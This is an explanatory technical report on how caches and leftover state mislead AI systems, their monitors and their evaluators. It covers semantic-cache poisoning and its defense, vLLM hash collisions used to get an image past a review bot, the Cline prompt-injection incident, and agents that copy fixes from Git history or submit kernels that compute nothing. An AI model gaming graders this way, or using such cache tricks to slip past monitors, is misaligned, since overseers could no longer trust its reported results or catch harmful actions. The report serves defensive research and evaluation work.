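Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, define more exactly what a semantic cache gets wrong. Let *k* be a stored question, *q* a new one, *E* the embedding model and *τ* the threshold. For each stored question there are two sets of new questions:

- the accepted queries, *A*ₖ = {*q* : cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*)) ≥ *τ*}
- the valid queries, *V*ₖ, for which the stored answer is correct and complete

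An ideal cache would accept all valid questions and no others. Rejecting a valid question causes an unnecessary model call, and accepting an invalid one returns a bad answer. Poisoning deliberately causes the second error for other people's questions. If an invalid question is at least as similar to *k* as a valid one, every threshold that accepts the valid question also accepts the invalid one.

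Suppose that *k* and *q* both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and that the stored answer is the Matterhorn. The questions match, so *q* is in *A*ₖ. The right answer is Mont Blanc, so *q* is not in *V*ₖ. No similarity threshold can help, because the error is in the stored answer and not in the matching of the questions.

Information theory gives a general form of this problem. Let *Y* be whether a hit is valid, *X* the full text of both questions and the stored answer, and *Z* the embeddings of the two questions. *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the amount of information that *X* carries about *Y*. If the text contains relevant information that the embeddings lack, then

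*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) < *I*(*Y*; *X*)

In the mountain example, suppose the stored answer is equally likely to be Mont Blanc or the Matterhorn. The full text determines whether the hit is valid, so *I*(*Y*; *X*) is one bit. The question embeddings are the same in both cases, so *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is zero, and any method that uses only those embeddings can do no better than chance.

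In this example the information is missing because *Z* leaves out the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also claim that embeddings lose useful information about the questions themselves, and they tested this on their hardest class of poisoned entries. A classifier that used only the question embeddings blocked 61.5% of the bad hits, and adding an embedding of the answer raised this to 76.3%. A classifier that used the measures below, which draw on parts of the stored text, blocked 96.7%.

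### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

In the attacks that Zhang, Yao and colleagues studied, the stored question contains extra text that led the model to give the false answer. An ordinary user's question lacks this text, so deleting it should bring the rest of the stored question closer to the new one. *Deletion Gain* measures the largest such improvement:

DG(*k*, *q*) = max cos(*E*(*s*), *E*(*q*)) − cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*))

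The maximum is over shortened versions *s* of the stored question, each one continuous stretch of it. For an honest rewording, deleting words usually lowers the similarity, so the gain is near zero or negative.

Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a gain. The *Answer Check* therefore tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer *y*. With *s** as the shortened version that gave the largest gain, it uses two measures:

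- ADL = cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*y*)) − cos(*E*(*s**), *E*(*y*)), the similarity to the answer that the deletion removes
- Echo, the number of distinct deleted words that appear in the answer but not in the new question (ignoring common words such as articles)

The cache rejects a hit if the Deletion Gain exceeds its threshold and either ADL exceeds its own threshold or Echo is at least 1. For one poisoned entry, the best deletion raised the similarity from 0.97411 to 0.99594, a gain of 0.02183 against a threshold of about 0.0026. One deleted word appeared in the answer, which met the Echo condition, so the cache rejected the hit. In a harmless entry about the longest English word, deleting "Please tell me" produced a larger gain, 0.04754, but Echo was zero and ADL was negative, so the cache returned the answer.

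Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested the defense on about 2,400 poisoned entries from three classes of attack. With thresholds set to reject 5% of good hits, it blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of the poisoned entries, depending on the class. The share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell from 30.0% to 0.6% in the class that was hardest to detect, and from 80.2% to 2.6% and 91.6% to 1.4% in the other two. With other embedding models, the defense blocked 70.5% to 79.8% of entries in the hardest class. A language model judge blocked only about 70% in its worst class and took 4.4 seconds per hit. The defense's checks take about a tenth of a millisecond or less because the cache computes the embeddings they need when it stores an entry.

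They also tested attackers who adapted to the defense. One attacker knew the rule and its thresholds and could see the Deletion Gain of each attempt. The defense blocked only 33% of this attacker's attempts, but most of the attempts it let through did not produce the false answer, and the success rate fell from 26.2% to 2.5%. An attacker who also knew the victim's exact question in advance still succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7%. In the models they tested, text that was harder to separate from the question also tended to be worse at producing the false answer, but other models may behave differently.

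The defense rests on three main assumptions:

- The language model answers every plain rewording of the target question correctly, so a false answer must come from added text. If the model itself believed that the Matterhorn was the tallest mountain in the Alps, the stored question would contain nothing suspicious to delete.
- The cache key includes everything the attacker wrote. Some services use only the last message of a conversation as the key, so the text that caused the false answer may be missing from it.
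- The operator sets the thresholds using good hits from the same service.

An answer that was correct when saved but is now out of date would probably also pass, since it needs no added text. The defense is not a general remedy for ordinary mismatches either. On real prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.90, it wrongly rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid hits. The published figures imply that it caught about 35% of invalid hits among chat prompts, 9% in a classification dataset and 3% among web searches.

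By the benchmark's labels, 84.2% of those chat hits were invalid, far more than Xin and Abouelseoud found on the same benchmark at the looser threshold of 0.80. The two studies used different embeddings, so a threshold that worked in one system may not work in another.

### If a monitor reused verdicts by similarity

None of these studies tested a monitor, so the consequences for monitoring are an inference. Suppose a monitor grades each action of a coding agent and reuses the verdict on the most similar earlier action. Copying the live database over the test database may be routine, but copying the test database over the live one destroys customer data. The two descriptions use almost the same words, so the monitor could reuse the verdict on the routine action for the destructive one. Xin and Abouelseoud found that such reversals, like converting audio to video and video to audio, were among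 the hardest pairs for their checker to tell apart.

A monitor that reuses saved verdicts can have a low overall error rate and still miss many harmful actions. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the cache returns an old "safe" verdict for 5 of those 10 but makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is 0.05%, a tenth of the strictest limit that Cui and colleagues tested, but the monitor misses half of the harmful actions. Auditing a random 5% of hits would find one in 20 of these misses on average. An error limit for saved verdicts should therefore count missed harmful actions separately.

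The monitored agent would also add entries to the cache, since the monitor stores a verdict on each new action. A "safe" verdict can be correct for a harmless action but wrong for a similar, harmful one. Deletion Gain and the Answer Check would have little to detect, because the stored verdict is correct for the original action and no added text was needed to produce it.

Requiring an exact match on the action and its context prevents the cache from returning one action's verdict for a different one. A compromise would be to reuse cached alarms for similar actions and grade everything else afresh. A mismatch would then cause an unnecessary review but would not hide a harmful action.

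A semantic cache inside the agent can mislead a monitor even if the monitor has no cache. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' agent tests, a cache hit skipped both the model's reasoning and the tool execution, and the agent received the saved result. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would find none for that step, and the old result might look new in the transcript. To make such steps visible, the harness would need to record every hit, along with the stored question, the similarity score and the time the entry was saved.

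## Caches shared between trusted and untrusted jobs

Some caches store intermediate results rather than finished answers. A model server saves numbers it computed while processing a prompt, and a build system saves files it needs to assemble a program. Jobs with very different levels of trust often share a cache, so a job that screens content or holds passwords can read data left there by a stranger's request.

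### The key-value cache

In each layer of a language model, every token gets three vectors, called its query, key and value. To process token *i*, the layer compares that token's query *q*ᵢ with the key *k*ⱼ of every token up to and including *i*, and takes a weighted average of their values *v*ⱼ:

outputᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, with *a*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. Adding text at the end of a prompt does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the server stores them in a *key-value (KV) cache* instead of computing them again. (These keys are unrelated to cache keys.)

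*Prefix caching* extends the saving to separate requests that begin with the same text. Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a 2026 study of caches in model servers, give the example of two prompts that begin "You are a helpful" and continue with "code assistant" or "translation assistant". vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, cuts each prompt into blocks. It computes the cache key *K*ₙ of block *B*ₙ by hashing the block together with the previous block's cache key:

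*K*ₙ = *H*(*K*ₙ₋₁, *B*ₙ)

If the blocks are "You are", "a helpful" and "code assistant", the system can reuse the first two for the translation prompt and only has to compute a new third block.

Each block's cache key has to include the previous block's key because, from the second layer on, a token's attention keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. The same paragraph therefore has different attention keys and values after a different opening. Reusing a block gives the same result as recomputing it only if every token matches, from the start of the prompt to the end of that block.

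*When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that picks one answer from those given by several agents. To save time, the system reuses KV state even though the contexts only partly match. On math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, the accuracy of the final answers could look stable while the judge's choices differed greatly from those it made with full computation. Reuse weakened the judge's attention between the competing answers, especially for answers late in the prompt.

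Accuracy can hide such a change when several candidates are correct, because picking a different correct answer doesn't affect the score. A ranking of the agents based on the judge's choices could still change.

### Hash collisions in vLLM

When the server reuses a block, the model works from the saved keys and values instead of processing the block's tokens. If two different blocks have the same cache key (a collision), the model may answer one request as if it contained text from another. The request's log would still show the text the user sent.

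Until version 0.7.2, vLLM computed its cache keys with Python's built-in hash function. Python 3.12 made one input to that calculation a predictable constant, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), the official record of the vulnerability. Someone who knew which prompts a service used could then deliberately fill the cache with state from a different prompt that produced the same key. MITRE lists no workaround other than upgrading.

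Accidental collisions were never a practical concern. Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions*, a copy of the developers' advisory, estimates one accidental collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average prompt length of 300. That fits a hash with 2⁶⁴ values and 15 million saved entries, since 2⁶⁴ / 15,000,000 is about 1.2 trillion. But the estimate assumes random inputs, not inputs chosen to collide. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested vLLM 0.6.4, which predates the fix, and found a collision after searching for about 30 minutes on two processor cores. The cache then returned the planted state every time.

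The fix made collisions hard to predict but did not eliminate them. According to the advisory, a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 offers the best protection, though it is slower and uses more memory.

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the vulnerability's severity at 2.6 out of 10. The rating is based on the assumption that an attack is difficult, requires some access and an action by a user, and has a limited effect on data integrity. That seems reasonable for a chatbot, but if the model screens content or approves transactions, one wrong reply can do more damage than the rating implies.

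### Other weaknesses in model servers

Wu, Ying and colleagues derive four rules for a safe cache:

- If the server converts two inputs to the same bytes before hashing, the inputs must mean the same thing.
- Users or groups that should not share entries must have different cache keys.
- Different bytes must have a negligible chance of producing the same hash.
- The cache may return an entry only after a match that satisfies the other rules.

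Five of the seven surveyed model servers with prefix caches used hashes that allowed collisions. SGLang, one of the two exceptions, finds the longest matching prefix by comparing token sequences in a tree, so its prefix cache does not depend on a hash.

vLLM broke the rule about conversion to bytes when it hashed an image's pixel data without its dimensions or color palette. A 600×400 image can contain the same sequence of pixel values as a 400×600 image but look different, and the cache would treat the two as the same image. Video and other multidimensional data had similar problems, while audio was safer because vLLM stored it as a single sequence.

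Wu, Ying and colleagues used this weakness to get a prohibited image past an image-review bot running on vLLM. The bot was a test system, but it did the job of a monitor, so the result is directly relevant to monitoring. Saved state from an acceptable image replaced the image under review. The new image never reached the review model, so a better model would not have helped.

Wu, Ying and colleagues name six affected projects, and the developers of all six acknowledged the problems. vLLM, AIBrix and the semantic cache GPTCache adopted some of the proposed defenses, which include adding randomness to the hash, using a cryptographic hash and converting inputs to bytes without losing information.

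### State left over from a rejected branch

An agent may explore a course of action that the application then rejects. The application deletes that branch from the transcript and continues from an earlier point, but the model server may still hold KV state computed from the deleted text. Servers have good reason to keep a session's state while an agent pauses for a tool call. *Continuum*, a 2026 scheduling method for model servers, is based on the observation that many of these pauses are short enough to make this worthwhile.

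In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether the leftover state changes what an agent does. The agent had to gather information, choose a recipient and deliver a sensitive document. Its instructions authorized delivery only to the finance desk. During the run, a document, a tool result or a user's message named a different recipient. The application rejected the branch containing that content and removed it from the transcript.

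At the decision step, the model received identical new tokens and continued either from the retained KV cache or from one the application had rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. Any difference in the decision therefore had to come from the cache. The 63 cases combined seven open models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, three sources for the rejected text and three strengths of wording.

The agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the retained cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In all 63 cases, the retained cache led to the same outcome as leaving the rejected text in the prompt, so deleting the text from the transcript without rebuilding the cache did not change any of the outcomes.

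Zhang and Yang also replaced only the wrong recipient's name in the cached text with neutral tokens, keeping the length the same. All 25 failures disappeared, so neither the length of the cache nor the position of the tokens had caused them. The rejected text caused failures in 7 of 21 cases when it was worded neutrally, compared with 10 of 21 when it contained a command.

Two models failed in all nine of their cases, a third failed in six, a fourth in one, and the other three in none. The total of 25 failures therefore depends heavily on which models Zhang and Yang chose, and it is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail. The three models with no failures also received the leftover state but did not act on it in these tests.

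The application used the session's identifier as the key for the retained cache, and that identifier stayed the same when the transcript changed. In the notation of the first section, *x* included the rejected branch and *x′* did not, but both had the same key. Prefix caches that match exact tokens, such as those in vLLM and SGLang, avoid this failure because the deleted tokens are no longer in the request. Commercial services do not reveal enough for outsiders to know whether they are affected. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also expect the failure mainly in sessions that keep state over many turns.

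Two precautions a developer might try were not enough. Zhang and Yang rolled back the transcript with the built-in function of LangGraph, a popular framework for agents, and confirmed that the rejected text was gone. The agent still failed in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph does not guarantee that it will restore the model server's state, so each component worked as designed and the failures came from combining them. In a separate test on five models, an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14 of 45, but the leftover state has no label that marks it as rejected.

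Three repairs worked in every case tested: rebuilding the cache from the cleaned transcript, cutting it back to the last accepted token, and restoring a copy saved before the branch. All three affect only one session. For a server with 64 customers, Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one session's cache takes about 0.1 seconds, while clearing the whole cache requires 6.5 seconds of recomputation and disrupts every customer. They extrapolated these times from measurements on a single server.

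Zhang and Yang did not test a monitor. A monitor that read only the cleaned transcript would presumably find no reason for the agent's choice of recipient, but it could still compare the recipient with the authorized list. The experiment's document delivery program deliberately did not enforce that list. Enforcing it would have blocked the deliveries, but the model's decision would still have been wrong.

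### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of users. Its developers test and publish it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows. Workflows can save files in a cache so that later runs don't have to download or build them again.

In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted and answered incoming issues, the public reports and requests that users file. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it, so a prompt injection in an issue could make the workflow run a stranger's code. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw. His *Clinejection* and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) agree that it was serious because the triage workflow, though it had few permissions of its own, shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which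 had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

The two accounts and the maintainers' security advisory give this timeline:

- **December 21, 2025:** Cline added the triage workflow.
- **January 1, 2026:** Khan reported the flaw privately and received no answer, despite several follow-ups.
- **January 31 to February 3:** The nightly release workflow failed in ways that Khan later recognized as signs of a poisoned cache.
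- **February 9:** Khan published the flaw. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its credentials.
- **February 17:** Somebody used a credential that was still valid to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

The unauthorized version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that nothing else in the package's working files had changed and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The harm was small because of what the intruder chose to publish, but the same credential could have published malicious code.

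Both accounts confirm that a path existed from the triage workflow to the publishing credentials, but it is less certain that the intruder used it. Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in but could not establish that the intruder entered through it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" exploited the workflow. Khan's own tests ran on a copy of the repository.

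The release workflow looked up its saved packages by a hash of the file that lists their exact versions, so the cache key correctly identified the packages it needed. But a matching key did not guarantee that the saved files were those packages. VirtusLab warns about this gap in shared build caches. GitHub prevents workflows from overwriting existing cache entries, but that did not stop the poisoning.

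In its first repair, Cline deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. To verify the change, it checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline also audited every release up to February 9 and correctly found nothing unauthorized. The audit could not rule out later use of a stolen credential, and the unauthorized release came eight days after the audited period.

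Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials. Its npm releases now use OpenID Connect, which verifies a workflow's identity without a long-lived password.

GitHub also changed its platform so that a workflow that outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). In September 2026, it added a setting called cache-mode that lets developers limit a workflow's access to the cache (Gooding, *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, 2026). *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reports that the repository of OpenAI's coding agent had a weakness similar to Cline's.

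### Who writes, who reads and what isolation costs

| | vLLM's prefix cache | Retained session state | Cline's build cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could influence an entry | Anyone who could send prompts | Anyone whose text reached the agent | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Who relied on it | Other users of the server | The next step of the same session | The nightly release workflow |
| Who produced the saved data | The model server | The model server | The workflow that wrote the entry |

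The last row of the table largely determines which repair is enough. In vLLM, the user chooses the prompt, but the server computes the keys and values. If the cache key reliably identifies the exact tokens, an untrusted user can add only correct entries, so a stronger hash solves the problem without reducing reuse. In a build cache, the job that writes an entry also supplies its contents. No hash of the inputs makes that safe, so the operator has to either restrict who can write entries or verify the contents separately.

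An operator of a model server may still want to give each customer a separate cache, in case the hash or the conversion to bytes has another flaw. The cost depends on how often each customer repeats a prefix. Suppose *T* customers each send *R* requests with the same prefix and no entries expire. A shared cache computes the prefix once and an isolated one computes it *T* times, so the shares of requests that reuse it are

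shared: 1 − 1/(*TR*)  isolated: 1 − 1/*R*

Isolating each customer's cache reduces reuse from 99.98% to 99% when 50 customers send 100 requests each, and from 99% to 50% when they send two each. A monitor that applies one long rubric to thousands of transcripts repeats the same prefix each time, so it would lose almost no reuse with a private prefix cache. Semantic caches lose far more reuse when isolated.

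Khan estimates that caching saves a release workflow a few minutes of build time, which is little to give up for a job that holds publishing credentials. GitHub's rule takes away even less, since untrusted workflows can still read what trusted ones saved. The few that relied on saving their own entries to the main branch's cache can no longer do so.

Applying this to monitoring is an inference, because Cline's agent sorted issues and was not a monitor. But a monitor, like that agent, reads text that an adversary may have written. If the monitor can run commands, the operator should treat its job as untrusted when deciding which jobs may write to a shared cache, even if the operator wrote all the monitor's code. The same applies to a coding agent under evaluation. If the agent can write to the cache from which the grading job installs its testing tools, it could change the tools that grade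 it. The grading job should install those tools afresh or use a cache that only trusted jobs can write to.

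## Benchmark environments that kept earlier results

Test environments, like caches, can hold earlier results that nobody meant to pass on, such as a later version of the code an agent has to repair or the answer the grader has just computed. An agent that gets hold of one can pass the test without doing the work. The earlier result is usually correct, so a grader that checks the answer more carefully will still wrongly credit the agent with producing it.

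### Later fixes in SWE-bench's repositories

In SWE-bench, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project and must repair the code. The harness then runs the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of 500 tasks, contains only problems that human reviewers judged solvable. The bugs are old, so later versions of the projects already contain the repairs.

The projects keep their code in Git, which stores every saved version, called a commit. To prepare a task, SWE-bench's maintainers copy the project and return its files to their state before the repair, but Git's storage can still contain the later commits. The maintainers' code for removing these commits missed some. CAISI recounts that in 2025, users discovered that agents were searching the history for later versions of the code. One agent, working on version 5.2.4 of the testing tool pytest, recognized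 that a later version had already fixed the bug and applied the same fix.

The maintainers released new containers (the isolated environments in which agents run) that leave out the later commits. They said the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs and apparently only recent models, but at that point they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts.

CAISI found a similar problem when it searched its own logs. Some of its agents used internet access to read or install newer versions of the code, and this produced a successful solution in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs.

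### The corrected score of IQuest-Coder-V1

The share can be far higher for a single model. IQuestLab first reported that its coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Outside readers found the lookups in transcripts that IQuestLab had also published. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history.

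*IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review by aicybr, reports that IQuestLab had used outdated Docker images (saved copies of the test environment) that still contained the later commits. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. Saved copies of a benchmark keep its flaws after the original is repaired, so evaluators should record which environment version produced each score.

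The score fell by only 5.2 points, although the copied answers covered about 20% of all tasks (a quarter of 81.4%). The model evidently solved many of those tasks without help in the second run. An evaluator who cannot rerun a test therefore has to decide what to do with the copied answers. Let *S* be the reported score and *u* the share of all tasks with a copied, correct answer. The two obvious corrections give very different results:

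- counting the copies as failures: *S* − *u* = 81.4% − 20.4% = 61%
- leaving those tasks out: (*S* − *u*)/(1 − *u*) = 61.0/79.6 ≈ 77%

Here the second correction gave a score close to the rerun's. It works if the agent copies equally often on tasks it could have solved and tasks it could not. If the agent looks for the answer mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are easier than average and the corrected score is too high.

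Other tests show larger gaps but do not isolate the effect of Git history. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog article on a newer coding benchmark, reports that the model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 percentage points lower with controls against cheating than without them. The controls closed several loopholes at once, including Git history.

A realistic test should let an agent use the Git history as programmers do, to find out when and why a bug appeared, even though deleting the whole history would be the simplest repair. Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes a narrower cleanup that the company runs before each task. It keeps every commit up to the task's starting point and removes other branches, Git's log of recent positions, and commits that nothing points to any more. Superconductor also blocks some direct web access because its agents had searched GitHub for the proposed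 change that contained the real solution.

### Work left behind by earlier trials

The later commits in SWE-bench came from the projects' human developers. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading Git history from its own previous trials. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks affected or the size of the advantage.

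Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time on its own, and an evaluator runs ten trials in an environment that keeps the results of each trial. Once one trial succeeds, every later trial finds the solution and copies it. Trial *i* fails only if the agent would have failed all of the first *i* trials on its own, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.7*ⁱ*, which reaches about 97% by the tenth trial.

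| Measure over ten trials | Clean environment | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 30% | 77% |
| Chance of at least one success | 97% | 97% |
| Chance that all ten succeed | 0.0006% | 30% |

The chance of at least one success stays the same because the first success is always genuine. The other two measures are badly wrong, and an evaluator using the last one would mistake a very unreliable agent for a fairly reliable one.

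Anthropic also warns that shared state makes trials statistically dependent even when no agent copies anything. Leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. If any two trials have correlation *ρ*, the standard error of the average over *n* trials is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

For ten trials, a success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.2, this gives a standard error of about 26 percentage points instead of the usual 16. The ten trials then give less information than four independent ones. Ten copies of one saved model output are the extreme case, with *ρ* = 1. Anthropic's remedy is to start every trial from a clean environment.

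### A GPU program that computed nothing

Earlier results can also remain in a computer's memory. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tests whether language models can write fast *kernels*, small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). Each of its 250 main tasks comes with a slower reference program. The grader checks that the model's program gives the same output as the reference and compares their running times.

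Some of the false successes listed in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* were kernels that did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the harness ran the reference program before the generated one. PyTorch, which manages the memory, does not necessarily clear a block before reusing it. A kernel that requested space for its output and wrote nothing there could therefore receive the block that still held the reference answer. The grader then found a perfect match and a running time close to zero.

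Comparing values cannot catch this, because the value is correct. The grader had no evidence that the kernel it was testing had written the output.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes an early case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, inspected its agents' solutions by hand and noticed one that was far too fast. It concluded that the kernel had probably received the reference solution's memory, and removed the result. Keeping it would have done limited damage, because METR averaged speedups using the geometric mean, which dampens extreme values. One false hundredfold speedup among about 220 tasks raises a geometric mean by roughly 2%, but it would add 0.45 to an ordinary average, raising 1.5 to almost 2.

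### Sakana AI's correction

METR published its findings on February 14, 2025. Six days later, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels. Sakana AI claimed the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code.

Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups, and by February 24 Sakana AI had issued a correction and an apology. In the statement, which Halfacree (2025) reprints in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company attributes some of the results to a "memory exploit" that let kernels avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and adds that the system could find other exploits. Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results after noticing that the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, but that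 first round of checks did not find every case.

The correction does not explain the memory exploit in detail. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that Sakana AI's kernel for multiplying triangular matrices worked by reusing the reference program's memory, which is the mechanism METR had suspected.

Not all the false speedups came from leftover results. The same paper attributes another Sakana AI result to a task whose correct output is always close to zero, which allowed a kernel that returned only zeros to pass. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists a speedup of 112 times for this task, one of the largest it reports.

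In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues write that the memory exploit affected "a small percentage of cases". Those few cases could still seriously undermine the headline claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times, because that claim rested on the fastest kernels, and a kernel that computes nothing will be among the fastest. They would hardly change the median speedup over all 250 tasks, which was only 1.34.

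Sakana AI later used a newer version of its system to measure the combined effect of KernelBench's loopholes. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the contaminated tasks. They excluded tasks with any kind of loophole, so the drop does not measure the effect of memory reuse alone. The remaining tasks may also have offered less room for legitimate speedups.

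### Repairs to the kernel tests

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work, a check that requires no knowledge of the exploit. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question, so the calculation takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. Any kernel that finishes in less than 0.14 milliseconds has skipped some of the work.

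The check is weak on very small tasks, where the fixed time needed to start a kernel makes it hard to tell a good kernel from one that does nothing. The lab enlarged many tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab did this mainly to make timings more informative, but the change should also make empty kernels easier to spot.

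Some tasks also carried internal state from one call to the next. The lab made that state an explicit input and output, so the grader can see and control it.

Agents can also exploit repeated timing. A harness runs a kernel many times, often on the same input, to get a stable measurement. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, reports that some agents wrote kernels that saved their first output and returned it on later runs, using the input's memory address as the cache key. The data at an address can change, so in real use such a kernel could return an old answer for new data. The benchmark's developers now copy the inputs and shift their location by 256 bytes on every run. They also have a judge look for this behavior.

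The most direct fix for the original fault would be to prevent the generated kernel from reading the reference answer, for example by running the kernel on a fresh input before computing that answer. Any older answer still in memory would then be for a different input and fail the comparison.

### CAISI's advice and its costs

CAISI defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. It calls the use of leaked answers "solution contamination" and the exploitation of faulty scoring "grader gaming". The SWE-bench history is a clear case of solution contamination. The empty kernels have features of both, because the answer leaked through memory and the grader did not check whether the kernels had written it.

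CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing files that reveal solutions, including Git histories, and preventing agents from editing anything used in scoring. It cites SWE-bench Verified, which typically resets its tests before grading an agent's work.

Files left by an agent can affect grading even after the tests are reset. Wang and colleagues found that SWE-bench restores known test files but leaves other files that the agent has added, and one such file can change the reported test results. Grading in a fresh environment would help only if the evaluator also controlled which of the agent's files went into it.

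Wang and colleagues' automated auditing tool, BenchJack, found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and produced near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. These results don't show how often ordinary agents cheat this way. When the researchers used BenchJack repeatedly to find and repair flaws in four of the better-designed benchmarks, the share of tasks open to cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%.

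CAISI's recommendations involve several compromises:

- **Internet access:** Blocking it prevents agents from looking up solutions but also stops them from installing software or reading documentation. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows package installation and selected sites in cybersecurity tests.
- **Rules in the prompt:** Vague rules invite shortcuts, while strict ones can forbid legitimate work. One of CAISI's old prompts banned looking up any further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The new prompt allows this.
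- **Published solutions:** Reviewer models recognize shortcuts more reliably when they have the intended solution. But a published solution can end up in a model's training data, or an agent can find it during a test. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request.

CAISI also advises evaluators to review transcripts with AI tools, because cheating is too rare for spot checks to find reliably. It began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, then used human checks to refine the rubric. In its published results, CAISI counted a detection only if the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. It describes the resulting rates as lower bounds.

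Timing checks complement transcript review, which reveals some uses of leftover results more easily than others. A search through Git history appears in the transcript as a command. Memory reuse leaves no such command, so the reviewer has to notice that the kernel's code never fills its output or that its running time is impossible.

Sharing transcripts lets outsiders find what the evaluator missed. The SWE-bench community could check past runs for use of the history loophole because the logs were public. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not.

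### Accidental benefit and deliberate use

A score is equally wrong whether an agent used a leftover on purpose or by accident. CAISI's definition of cheating does not require the agent to break an explicit rule, and CAISI does not try to establish what the model understood. But whether the agent acted on purpose matters for predicting its behavior elsewhere.

METR's single case could easily have been an accident. A programmer can forget to fill an output block, and the language model that wrote the kernel had no obvious way to predict what the memory would contain. But automated search can repeat such an accident. Sakana AI's system picked kernels that had passed the check, sorted them by speed and gave them to the models as examples for the next round. A kernel that passed by luck would look like an excellent example, and the models could copy its flaw into later kernels without detecting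 it.

Searching Git history for a later fix is deliberate, while leaving a block of memory unfilled may be accidental. But the search doesn't show that the agent knew it was cheating. Reading the history is normal programming practice, and an agent told only to fix a bug may reasonably think that an existing fix is fair to use. The evidence of intent is stronger if the agent searches even though the prompt forbids it, or if it tries to hide what it did. CAISI mentions a more controlled approach by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

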